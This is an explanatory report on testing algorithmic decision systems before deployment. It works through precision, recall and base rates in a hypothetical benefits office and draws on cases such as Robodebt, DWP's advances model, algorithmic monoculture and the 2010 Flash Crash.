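# Robustness testing of algorithmic decision systems before deployment

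## Decision systems and the terms used to test them

Algorithmic decision systems score or sort people, transactions or events, and institutions act on the results. Institutions use them to decide which benefits applications to check, which loans to grant, which job applicants to interview and which premises to inspect. Robustness testing means finding out, before an institution relies on such a system, how often the system errs and whether its performance holds when the data, people or circumstances change.

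### What counts as a decision system

A decision system is a model or set of rules, together with the threshold, staff and procedures that turn its output into a decision. The threshold is the score above which the institution treats a case differently, for example by sending it to an investigator.

An algorithmic decision system can be very simple. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains what federal systems must follow the country's rules on automation, covers fixed rules and regression (a formula that weighs several facts about a case) as well as generative AI. Coverage depends on whether the task involves judgment. The directive does not apply to a program that turns away everyone under 18 because a regulation sets that age, but it does apply to one that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the machine defined.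 This holds even if an officer makes the final decision, as long as the officer sees a score or summary from the program along the way.

A tester can read a fixed rule line by line, and the same facts always give the same result. Statistical models are harder to inspect, because they derive their scores from patterns in past cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions runs one on requests for advances, the early payments available to new claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, according to the department's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Staff review requests that score above the threshold, according to the legal magazine *Counsel*. Some offices use both techniques. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan's tool for checking food-aid cases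 combines AI with rule-based indicators.

A language model may output text rather than a score. The British Home Office, for example, has a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more, for caseworkers. In a trial, technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers used it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Such a tool has no threshold to adjust, and an error can be a missing sentence. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as an error before they start counting.

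The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) distinguishes the model from the larger machine-based system around it. The definition used here also includes the staff, because the same output can lead to very different decisions depending on who receives it and what they do with it. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes an American case in which two government staffers gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. They adopted the answers wholesale and ended more than 1,400 grants. When the government tried to distance itself from the chatbot's output, the court replied that officials had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. The words "at all" set a very low threshold. A test of the chatbot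 alone would have missed both that threshold and the absence of any real review.

At DWP, by contrast, staff see no risk rating and do not learn that the model made the referral. The department also mixes control cases in with the high-risk ones so that a referral does not by itself suggest guilt. Two offices could use the same model under these two arrangements and have very different rates of wrong decisions.

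### The benefits office and its numbers

A hypothetical benefits office receives 50,000 applications a year, of which 2,000 contain a serious error, meaning one that would lead to a substantially wrong payment. The base rate is the share of all cases that actually have the property the system looks for, here 4%. A model scores each application. The office has enough caseworkers to examine 5,000 applications a year, so it sets the score threshold to flag that many. Caseworkers check the flagged applications before payment and do not check the rest. The model flags 1,000 of the 2,000 applications with serious errors.

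| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 44,000 | 45,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 48,000 | 50,000 |

Three rates follow from the table, and each divides by a different total:

- Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags: 1,000 of 2,000, or 50%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 1,000 of 5,000, or 20%.
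- The false positive rate is the share of cases without the property that the system flags wrongly: 4,000 of 48,000, or 8.3%.

A precision of 20% is realistic. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, found that only 21% of DWP's targeted reviews of Universal Credit claims identify a payment error. Michigan's earlier unemployment system, MiDAS, had much lower precision. Blake reports that the state reviewed 22,000 of its fraud findings and judged 93% not to be fraud, which is a precision of 7%.

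Moving the threshold improves some rates and worsens others, without changing the model. If the office lowered the threshold until the model flagged 10,000 applications, the model might catch 1,400 of the errors. Recall would rise to 70%, but precision would fall to 14% and the false positive rate would more than double, to 17.9%.

The caseworkers' decisions also change the result. If they confirm 800 of the 1,000 correct flags and mistakenly uphold 400 of the 4,000 wrong ones, the office stops 40% of all serious errors and mishandles 400 sound applications. If they uphold every flag, the office stops 50% of serious errors but mishandles 4,000 sound applications. A tester who reports only the model's rates omits this tenfold difference in harm to applicants.

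When true cases are rare, a single overall percentage often gives false reassurance, because ordinary cases dominate it. The office could truthfully report that its model sorts 90% of applications correctly (the 1,000 correct flags plus the 44,000 sound applications that pass), or that about 92% of sound applications pass without a flag. A model that never flagged anything would sort 96% correctly and pass every sound application, but it would catch no errors.

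The base rate also governs precision directly. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The office's figures give a precision of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08), or 20%. If the base rate drops to 1% while recall and the false positive rate stay the same, only 500 applications contain a serious error. The model catches 250 of them and wrongly flags 4,125 sound applications, so precision falls below 6%. But the share of applications it sorts correctly rises from 90% to 91%, so anyone watching only that figure would conclude that the system had improved.

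Published figures often omit the totals that a reader needs for such calculations. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, reports that the model is 2.9 times as successful as a random sample at finding fraud. The comparable ratio for the invented office is 5, its precision of 20% divided by its base rate of 4%. But DWP doesn't give the two rates behind its ratio. A ratio of 2.9 could come from a precision of 3% and a base rate of about 1%, in which case 97% of flagged applicants would be legitimate, or from a precision of 58% and a base rate of 20%, in which case 42% would be.

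The number of case reviews in Michigan is uncertain. Blake reports $150,000 in potential payment errors across 17,500 case reviews, or less than $9 a review. A state official, in testimony quoted by Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), attributed the same sum to about 1,500 reviews, or $100 each. State officials have not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, so its precision can't be calculated from either account.

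Recall is the hardest of the three rates to obtain because it depends on errors that nobody noticed. The usual remedy is to have staff examine a random sample of unflagged cases. DWP does send some low-risk requests to staff for this purpose, but its assessment contains no recall figure. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), then the department's senior official, told Parliament that it had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests. The department has counted about 7,000 flagged requests that staff rejected over three years. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) converts this to about 2,300 a year, under 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances paid in 2024 to 2025. This figure covers only the fraud that was found, so the true base rate could be much higher.

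### Accuracy, robustness and security

All of these rates describe accuracy, which here means average performance on familiar data, or cases similar to those developers used to build the model. In statistics, the word has a narrower meaning, the overall share of correct results, which is the misleading 90% above. The European Union's AI Act uses the broader sense. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that it doesn't clearly define these terms.

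Robustness is the degree to which a system's performance and decisions stay the same when something changes. The institute takes its definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC 25059, which defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". Testers can't cover every circumstance, so in practice they name the changes that matter. Applicants may come to differ from those in the training data (distribution shift). The developers may have had a choice of equally accurate models that decide individual cases differently (predictive multiplicity). Or the office may redesign its form to ask for monthly instead of weekly income, so that a model that found half the errors in last year's applications (50% recall) finds far fewer in this year's.

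*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, an older DeepMind research post, uses a stricter definition from computer science, in which a robust system performs acceptably even in the worst case. DeepMind's researchers studied software agents that, on average, navigated simulated spaces as well as humans. By deliberately searching for hard cases, they found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. According to the post, no amount of testing can formally guarantee a system's behaviour. For a benefits office, a more workable standard is a list of plausible changes with a limit on the acceptable loss under each. Searching for the worst case is worthwhile where a single error does great damage, or where someone has a reason to look for weaknesses.

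Security is the protection of the system and its surroundings against attack. Much of it is ordinary computer security, such as keeping applicants' records confidential and the service running. If the system uses a learned model, an attacker can also alter an input to obtain a wrong decision (evasion) or corrupt the model's training data (poisoning). Evasion overlaps with robustness, because an applicant who discovers which answers avoid a flag needs no access to the office's computers.

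Good results on one of these properties are little evidence of good results on the others. A model can perform well on last year's files and badly after the form changes, and a model that handles both can run on a server that any former employee can still access. The properties can also conflict. The appliedAI Institute warns that pushing for the highest score on a test set may reduce robustness in the real world.

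### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Testing before release checks whether a system is fit to use. Monitoring checks whether it remains fit, but it uses decisions that have already reached people, so only testing before release can protect the first applicants. In the invented office, 4,000 sound applications a year go to review. If the office relies on quarterly monitoring to learn that this is too many, by the first report about 1,000 applicants will have waited for a check they did not need, and the office will have paid out on about 250 serious errors.

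DWP's model shows the sequence in practice. In a year of live requests, DWP found that claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but referrals in the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. It decided to retrain the model. The harm was probably modest in most cases, because the median delay for a referred request that staff then approved was one day. Still, DWP holds every claimant's date of birth and trained the model on past outcomes, so it could in principle have made the same comparison on old requests before launch. That comparison might have shown no disparity, since fraud changes over time, and monitoring is meant to detect changes that come after launch.

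Monitoring is also easy to neglect once a tool is in general use. The Home Office's trial of its summary tool found no effect on the quality of decisions, but caseworkers in the trial saw only summaries that specialists had already approved. The tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and the sampled error rate was higher than in the trial. The group is campaigning to have the tool suspended, but its figures come from ministers' answers and freedom-of-information requests. If the figures are right, the Home Office tested a decision system that included specialist review of every summary, then released a different one without that safeguard.

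Small live trials fall between the two activities. In a shadow run, the system processes live cases but staff ignore its output, so it affects nobody. The Government of Canada treats pilots as systems in production, subject to the full directive, because they affect people.

### The order of work

Testers set criteria first. The International Actuarial Association puts objectives and success criteria at the start, followed by pass criteria for individual test cases, before any work on data. An office that sees its results before setting a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate will be tempted to accept whatever the model achieved. The tester next measures errors on realistic data to get a baseline. Without it, a tester who sees a recall of 35% after a change of form cannot tell that it has fallen from 50%. The tester then varies the conditions, one at a time and in combination, and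 after that attacks the system as a dishonest applicant or an intruder would.

Pilots come late because their errors affect real people, and because faults that tests on old files can reveal are easier to fix before a pilot begins. Finally, competent reviewers who did not build the system check the evidence against the original criteria, and the institution decides whether to release the system, restrict its use or send it back for more work.

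## How errors in decision systems become risks to a society

The invented benefits office sends 4,000 sound applications a year to an unnecessary check, which burdens the applicants but is hardly a danger to a country. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) distinguishes failures within a system from the harm they cause outside it. The factors it lists as raising the danger include how many people a system reaches, how varied the conditions it meets are, and whether people can opt out. The framework classifies risks without measuring them, but the point about opting out clearly applies to benefits, because people who need the money can't apply elsewhere.

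An error in a decision system can harm a whole society if one institution repeats it many times, if many institutions share it, if fast systems react to one another, or if everyone depends on a single system that an attacker can reach. The first three have all caused harm on a national scale or beyond. Attackers have also shut down central services, but an attack that quietly alters the decisions of a widely shared model is still mainly a projection.

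### Volume: the Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated rule to claim back benefits from people whose income, it suspected, had been higher than they reported. Journalists named the scheme Robodebt. Australian law ties these benefits to what a person earned in each fortnight, but the department worked from annual tax records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the rule in steps:

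1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax office data.
2. Divide it evenly among the fortnights of that year.
3. Compare the result with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the averaged figure is higher, invite the person to show that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to show it, demand repayment.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then studies without pay and claims benefits for the other half. The rule spreads the annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 each. The student truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the rule counts A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights. An expert who reported to the later inquiry notes in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Anyone who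 could read the rule could have found this flaw by working through such an example, since it was not hidden inside a statistical model.

Officials had compared tax and benefits records for years, but staff capacity limited the damage. According to the inquiry's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about 52 times the earlier rate. It planned to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years.

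The invented office has a similar limit, since its caseworkers can examine only 5,000 applications. At 52 times the volume and the same error rates, its 4,000 wrong flags would become 208,000. The real outcome would probably be worse, because an office that has already examined its most suspicious cases must move on to less suspicious ones, where the base rate is lower and so is precision. The inquiry made a similar point about Robodebt, that the files staff had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money.

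In *Prygodicz*, a class action over Robodebt, the Australian government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged tax data. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It later refunded the money, and in June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

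The department had good evidence against the scheme before launch. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff calculated by hand, and just over 95% of the amounts differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure does not distinguish a one-dollar error from one of thousands, or show how many people would have been overcharged, but it was more than enough reason to measure the size of the errors before sending anyone a bill. In the same year, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

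Trials in 2015 also gave officials reason to expect that the rule would average most people's income by default, because only about 40% of the people the department wrote to made contact. By late January 2017, it had done so for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Some had never received the letter. Others had logged in and confirmed that the annual figure was right, without being warned that the system would then spread it across the year.

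*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* lists several other gaps. The department did not properly evaluate the trials before the full launch, and it put off user testing of the screens until 2017. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. The department went from only about 1,000 people in the last stage of the limited release to 20,000 notices a week. It also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online, which removed an obvious way to correct mistakes.

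Officials responsible for the Robodebt Scheme had a comparison showing that the calculation was usually wrong, trial results showing that most people did not respond, and legal advice casting doubt on the method. But they had not set a limit in advance that would have stopped the launch when the results came in, so more testing alone would not have been enough. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions and data behind such measures, open the rules of automated systems to independent experts, and test new programmes specifically for their effect on recipients.

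### Shared failure: one error at many institutions

One government ran Robodebt, but many separate institutions can produce a similar effect, even if each is small, when they rely on the same model, data or supplier.

Suppose a million suitable applicants each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, all five employers will reject about 10 of the same applicants (0.1⁵ × 1,000,000). If all five use one model and reject the same people, 100,000 applicants will get no offer from any of them.

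| Among one million suitable applicants | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong rejections in total | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| People with at least one wrong rejection | 409,510 | 100,000 |
| People with five wrong rejections | 10 | 100,000 |

The total number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases. Independent errors spread them over about 410,000 people, nearly all of whom still receive an offer from some employer, while a shared model concentrates them on 100,000 people who receive none. Every employer that tests its own system finds the same 10% error rate either way. No amount of testing at one employer can reveal the difference, because it depends on whether employers wrongly reject the same people.

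Even a small overlap in errors matters. If one in a hundred of each employer's wrong rejections comes from a flaw common to all five, and the rest are independent, about 1,000 people in a million have no offer. That is a hundred times as many as if all the errors were independent. Buying from different suppliers helps only if their models make different mistakes.

Offices that share a model also lose the chance to detect a problem by comparing their results. Suppose twenty offices identical to the invented one buy the same model, and a new application form reduces its recall from 50% to 35%. Each office misses 300 more serious errors a year, or 6,000 across the country. If the offices had used different models, some would probably have performed better on the new form, and the difference would have prompted questions. With one model, recall falls at every office together, so each office can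 assume its results are normal.

Sharing a model can do damage without any sudden shock or breakdown, even when the model is more accurate than what it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms that hire in turn from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is available to both and more accurate than either evaluator. They proved that, under certain conditions, each firm gains by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their evaluators.

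When two firms use the same ranking, the firm hiring second has to take the next name on the list its rival has just used, so a mistake near the top affects both. With a separate list, it can often hire its own first choice. Consider an example with two strong applicants and one weak one, using the Mallows model, a standard model of error-prone rankings. Human evaluators rank the weak applicant first 14.3% of the time, and the algorithm does so 12.9% of the time. The firms hire both strong applicants in 59.9% of cases if they use their own evaluators, and in a slightly lower 59.5% if both use the algorithm. Sharing the algorithm becomes better once it makes that mistake less than about 12.6% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that an improvement at each firm does not guarantee an improvement overall, but it does not show that shared models are generally harmful.

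Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extended the analysis to a market with many employers and applicants, where applicants also choose between offers. They found results more favourable to a shared algorithm. It still selects weaker applicants when its errors follow well-behaved patterns, but it gives more applicants their first choice of employer. It also reduces the advantage of people who can afford to send out many applications, because applying again to the same algorithm does not get them a fresh evaluation. Whether an individual gains depends on how employers value them and how much they fear ending up with nothing. These results assume a functioning market in which places get filled. They apply poorly to benefits, where there is no fixed number of places and another person's gain does not offset the loss to someone whom a shared fraud model excludes.

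In experiments, models failed the same people more often than chance would predict. *Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani et al., 2022) compared how often every system in a group failed a given person with how often this would happen if the systems' errors were independent. On standard fairness datasets, models that shared training data reliably produced more of these complete failures. When the systems instead shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, the results were mixed and depended on the adaptation method.

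In *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems across 11 datasets of text, images and speech and found some cases that every system got wrong. When one system improved, it mostly did so on cases that a competitor already handled correctly, so the number of cases that every system got wrong hardly fell. The tasks were classification exercises, such as recognising speech, rather than decisions about jobs or benefits, so the study does not show how shared errors affect people subject to such decisions.

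Different language models also often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures. If that continues, institutions that each choose the best available model will increasingly make the same mistakes, even if they use different suppliers.

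These studies do not establish how many people have lost every job offer or every loan because of a shared model. The clearest case of large-scale shared failure comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, investors around the world relied on a few rating agencies to score mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those given that rating in 2006. Commercial pressure on the agencies played a part, but their models had also underestimated how many borrowers would default together. Because thousands of institutions based decisions on the same few agencies' ratings, they were exposed to the same errors.

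In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge risk and misprice credit at the same time. It also warned that trading firms with similar models could take similar positions and sell together under stress. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, treats reliance on a few AI suppliers as a vulnerability. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that most authorities were still at an early stage of tracking it. These risks are plausible, but neither report describes a crisis that AI has caused.

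### Speed and interaction: the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. That September, the staffs of the country's two market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Their account begins with one large investor that wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares by selling 75,000 futures contracts (agreements tied to the future level of a share index) worth over $4 billion.

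The investor used an algorithm to make the sale. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it was instructed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Such a limit can keep a seller from overwhelming the market when high volume means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it did not mean that. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. Each resale added to the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

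The result was a feedback loop. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume doubles, it sells 9,000, although real demand has not grown. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The algorithm finished its sale in about 20 minutes. Within the previous twelve months, the same investor had made a sale at least as large using manual trading and several algorithms that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell.

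*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes how traders who profit from price differences then carried the shock to other markets within minutes. Other participants withdrew, and Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* notes that with so few orders left, some securities traded at absurd prices. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover.

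Chilton says no single factor caused the crash. Investors were already nervous about Europe's economy, and buyers had become scarce before the large sale began. Five years later, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. How much each factor contributed is still disputed, but in all the accounts, programs responded to one another faster than people could intervene.

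A developer could have tested the selling algorithm from the Flash Crash on recorded market data and found nothing wrong, because recorded prices do not react to new orders. The program followed its instructions exactly, and the danger appears only in a test where other participants respond. A single faulty program can also do serious harm quickly. In 2012, one caused the broker Knight Capital to lose more than $400 million in under an hour.

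Outside finance, the evidence is much thinner. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that as AI systems begin to place orders, route vehicles and allocate medical resources, most of the harm to society will come from rare conditions in which many things go wrong together. They offer this as a framework for design, not a measurement. Feedback loops are possible even in a slow-moving benefits office. If the invented office's model treats an earlier investigation as a sign of risk, each wrong flag raises the chance of another. If other agencies also use that record, one mistake can lead to checks on an applicant's housing, tax and benefits.

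### A single point for an attacker

Institutions that share a decision system also share its weaknesses, so an attacker can gain more by finding one. If twenty benefits offices use different models, a criminal group has to find a way to avoid being flagged by each, whereas a false application that passes at one office will probably pass at all of them if they use the same model. An attacker who wants disruption rather than money could instead make the model flag large numbers of sound applications. The invented office can examine 5,000 applications a year, or about 100 a week, so a thousand extra flags would occupy its caseworkers for about ten weeks while people waited for payments they were entitled to.

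The best-documented attacks of this kind have made a central service unavailable. In February 2024, criminals disabled the systems of Change Healthcare, a company that carries insurance claims and coverage checks between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. When the American Hospital Association (2024) surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. Most of these hospitals had not been breached themselves but depended on Change Healthcare.

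An attack of that sort is obvious because claims stop moving. A change to a shared model's decisions could go unnoticed for much longer, particularly if most results remained correct. The Sarao case shows that people will manipulate automated markets for profit, and fraudsters routinely look for weak points in individual systems. But an attack in which a hostile group harms a whole population by corrupting a shared decision model remains hypothetical. The case for preparing for one rests on institutions' known dependence on a few suppliers.

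### The objection that officials also err together

Real employers do not make independent mistakes, although the comparison of one shared model with five employers assumes that they do. They read the same CVs, attend the same training and often hold the same prejudices, so every employer may reject a suitable applicant with a gap in their work history even if none of them uses an algorithm. Officials who follow the same manual can also make the same mistakes.

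Robodebt supports this objection. Officials had used income averaging in some form for decades. When criticism grew in January 2017, a senior manager sent colleagues an email defending the method, and its arguments later shaped what both departments told ministers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she knew almost nothing about averaging. Specialists in the department had drafted the text for her, so readers treated it as authoritative. In effect, a chain of officials relied on one source, much as institutions might rely on one model.

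The outside check had a similar defect because it relied on information from the departments under investigation. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The anti-corruption commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office. The scheme resumed and continued until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

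People can make the same mistakes as one another, so a fair test should compare a shared model's errors with those that people actually make. Toups and colleagues made this comparison for the diagnosis of skin conditions from photographs. They found racial disparities in the accuracy of both doctors and models. In the cases that every model got wrong, they found a further racial disparity that did not appear among the doctors. This suggests that human errors overlap in different ways from model errors, but one medical dataset can't show whether the same is true in hiring or benefits.

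Human institutions also give people more room to depart from routine. Under the older system, a compliance officer could telephone an employer and discover that the averaged figure was wrong. During the crisis of January 2017, the acting head of the department, whose background was in property and procurement, asked where the law authorised averaging. His colleagues had told him only that officials had always done it that way. His question did not stop the scheme, but it led lawyers to examine whether averaging was lawful. An automated rule applied to 20,000 people a week leaves no room for such checks and questions unless its designers provide it.

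### Whether these harms are security risks

The previous section used "security" to mean protection against attack. Some institutions and writers use it more broadly, to mean protection against anything that could seriously disrupt a society. People disagree about whether the broader sense should apply to faulty decision systems, and the choice affects who tests them and who is allowed to see the results.

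People who see the harm as a matter of rights and administrative justice start with the individual decision. A government that demands money without legal authority wrongs the first person it bills, whether or not it bills another 432,999. The courts and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme took this approach. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving the new settlement, Beach (2026) uses headings that call the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and refer to misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. The remedies that follow from this view are refunds, a right of appeal, published rules and penalties for officials.

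Central banks and financial regulators start with the whole system and ask whether banks can keep lending, whether trading can continue, and how far one failure will spread. People who protect infrastructure or public order reason similarly. This approach is better at finding the kind of overlap that each employer in the example above missed, because it covers many institutions. It also comes with established tools, such as stress tests, mandatory incident reporting and limits on dependence on one supplier.

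The word "security" has drawbacks, however. It suggests an outside enemy, but the government itself designed Robodebt, and the people who needed protection were its own citizens. Security work also tends towards secrecy. An agency can reasonably withhold the exact threshold of a fraud model so that applicants can't work around it. But Robodebt lasted as long as it did partly because debt notices did not explain the calculation and officials kept unfavourable legal advice to themselves. The royal commission recommended more openness, including access to algorithms for independent experts. A department that classed its decision systems as security matters would have a ready argument for rejecting that recommendation.

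A threshold based on danger to society would also miss serious wrongs. The 433,000 people affected by Robodebt were less than 2% of Australia's population, and the scheme did not threaten the country's infrastructure or financial system. A tester using that threshold might have approved it.

The narrower usage is therefore safer. The Flash Crash and shared credit models are financial stability problems, an attack on a common supplier is a security problem, and Robodebt was a failure of lawful administration on a national scale. An office choosing its tests needs to start with a limit on the harm it may do to any one applicant and a separate estimate of what would happen if the same error affected everyone at once.

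## Deciding what to test and what counts as a pass

Before testing, the tester has to settle which decision the system will influence, what the system should find, and how many errors the institution will accept.

### The decision and the people it affects

A stated purpose such as "finding errors in benefits applications" is too vague to test. The hypothetical benefits office could instead write that the system selects about 100 applications a week for a caseworker to check before the first payment, and that it does not refuse payments, open fraud inquiries or affect later applications. If a manager later uses the same scores to refuse payments, a wrong flag does far more harm than the short wait it caused before, and the original test results no longer justify using the system.

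The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 9*, part of Australia's technical standard for AI in government, requires agencies to define the problem, the intended use and the people affected. It also tells them to describe the problem without presupposing a technology. For example, an agency could write "2,000 applications a year would lead to a substantially wrong payment" instead of "We need a model that predicts errors", and then ask why the errors occur. If one confusing question about income caused half of them, rewriting it could prevent as many errors as the model would find, without checking anyone.

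The system also affects some people it never flags. An applicant who forgets to list a child may receive too little money, and a flag would help that person. The office therefore has to decide whether to look for all serious errors or only those that cost it money.

### Whether the target is the right one

A model learns to predict a target recorded in past data. Institutions often have no record of what they care about, so developers use a convenient substitute as the target. Measuring how well the model predicts the substitute can't show whether the substitute was a good choice, so testers have to check that choice before they measure accuracy.

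American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients whose complex needs called for extra help. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more, and by some measures of accuracy cost looked like a good substitute for health. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on treating Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

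The manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers to change the algorithm's target to a combination of predicted cost and the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

Researchers call this fault label bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* lists it among the faults to look for when defining a model, and includes a question on whether the target properly represents patients' outcomes or needs. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose a wider set of questions for developers to answer and document when deciding whether to build a predictive tool.

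The benefits office could easily make the same mistake. Suppose 1,400 of its 2,000 serious errors would overpay the applicant and 600 would underpay, but caseworkers recorded only overpayments in the past. A model trained on those records might find 950 of the overpayments and 50 of the underpayments. Its recall measured against the same records would be 68% (950 of 1,400). Its real recall would be 50% (1,000 of 2,000), and its recall for underpayments only 8% (50 of 600). The office can find this out by having caseworkers recheck a few hundred past applications for both kinds of error.

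### Whether anyone can predict it

Some outcomes are hard to predict however good the data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families in a long-running American study, and the organisers judged the predictions on cases the teams had not seen. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that some teams relied on social theory and earlier research, while others began with a very large number of variables. Three of the outcomes were yes-or-no events: layoff (21% of the training cases), job training (23%) and eviction (6%). Even the best entries predicted poorly and did little better than a simple benchmark model.

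Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) note in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that predictions of life outcomes can be surprisingly inaccurate, whether experts or algorithms make them. To find out why, they interviewed 40 families that a study had followed for decades.

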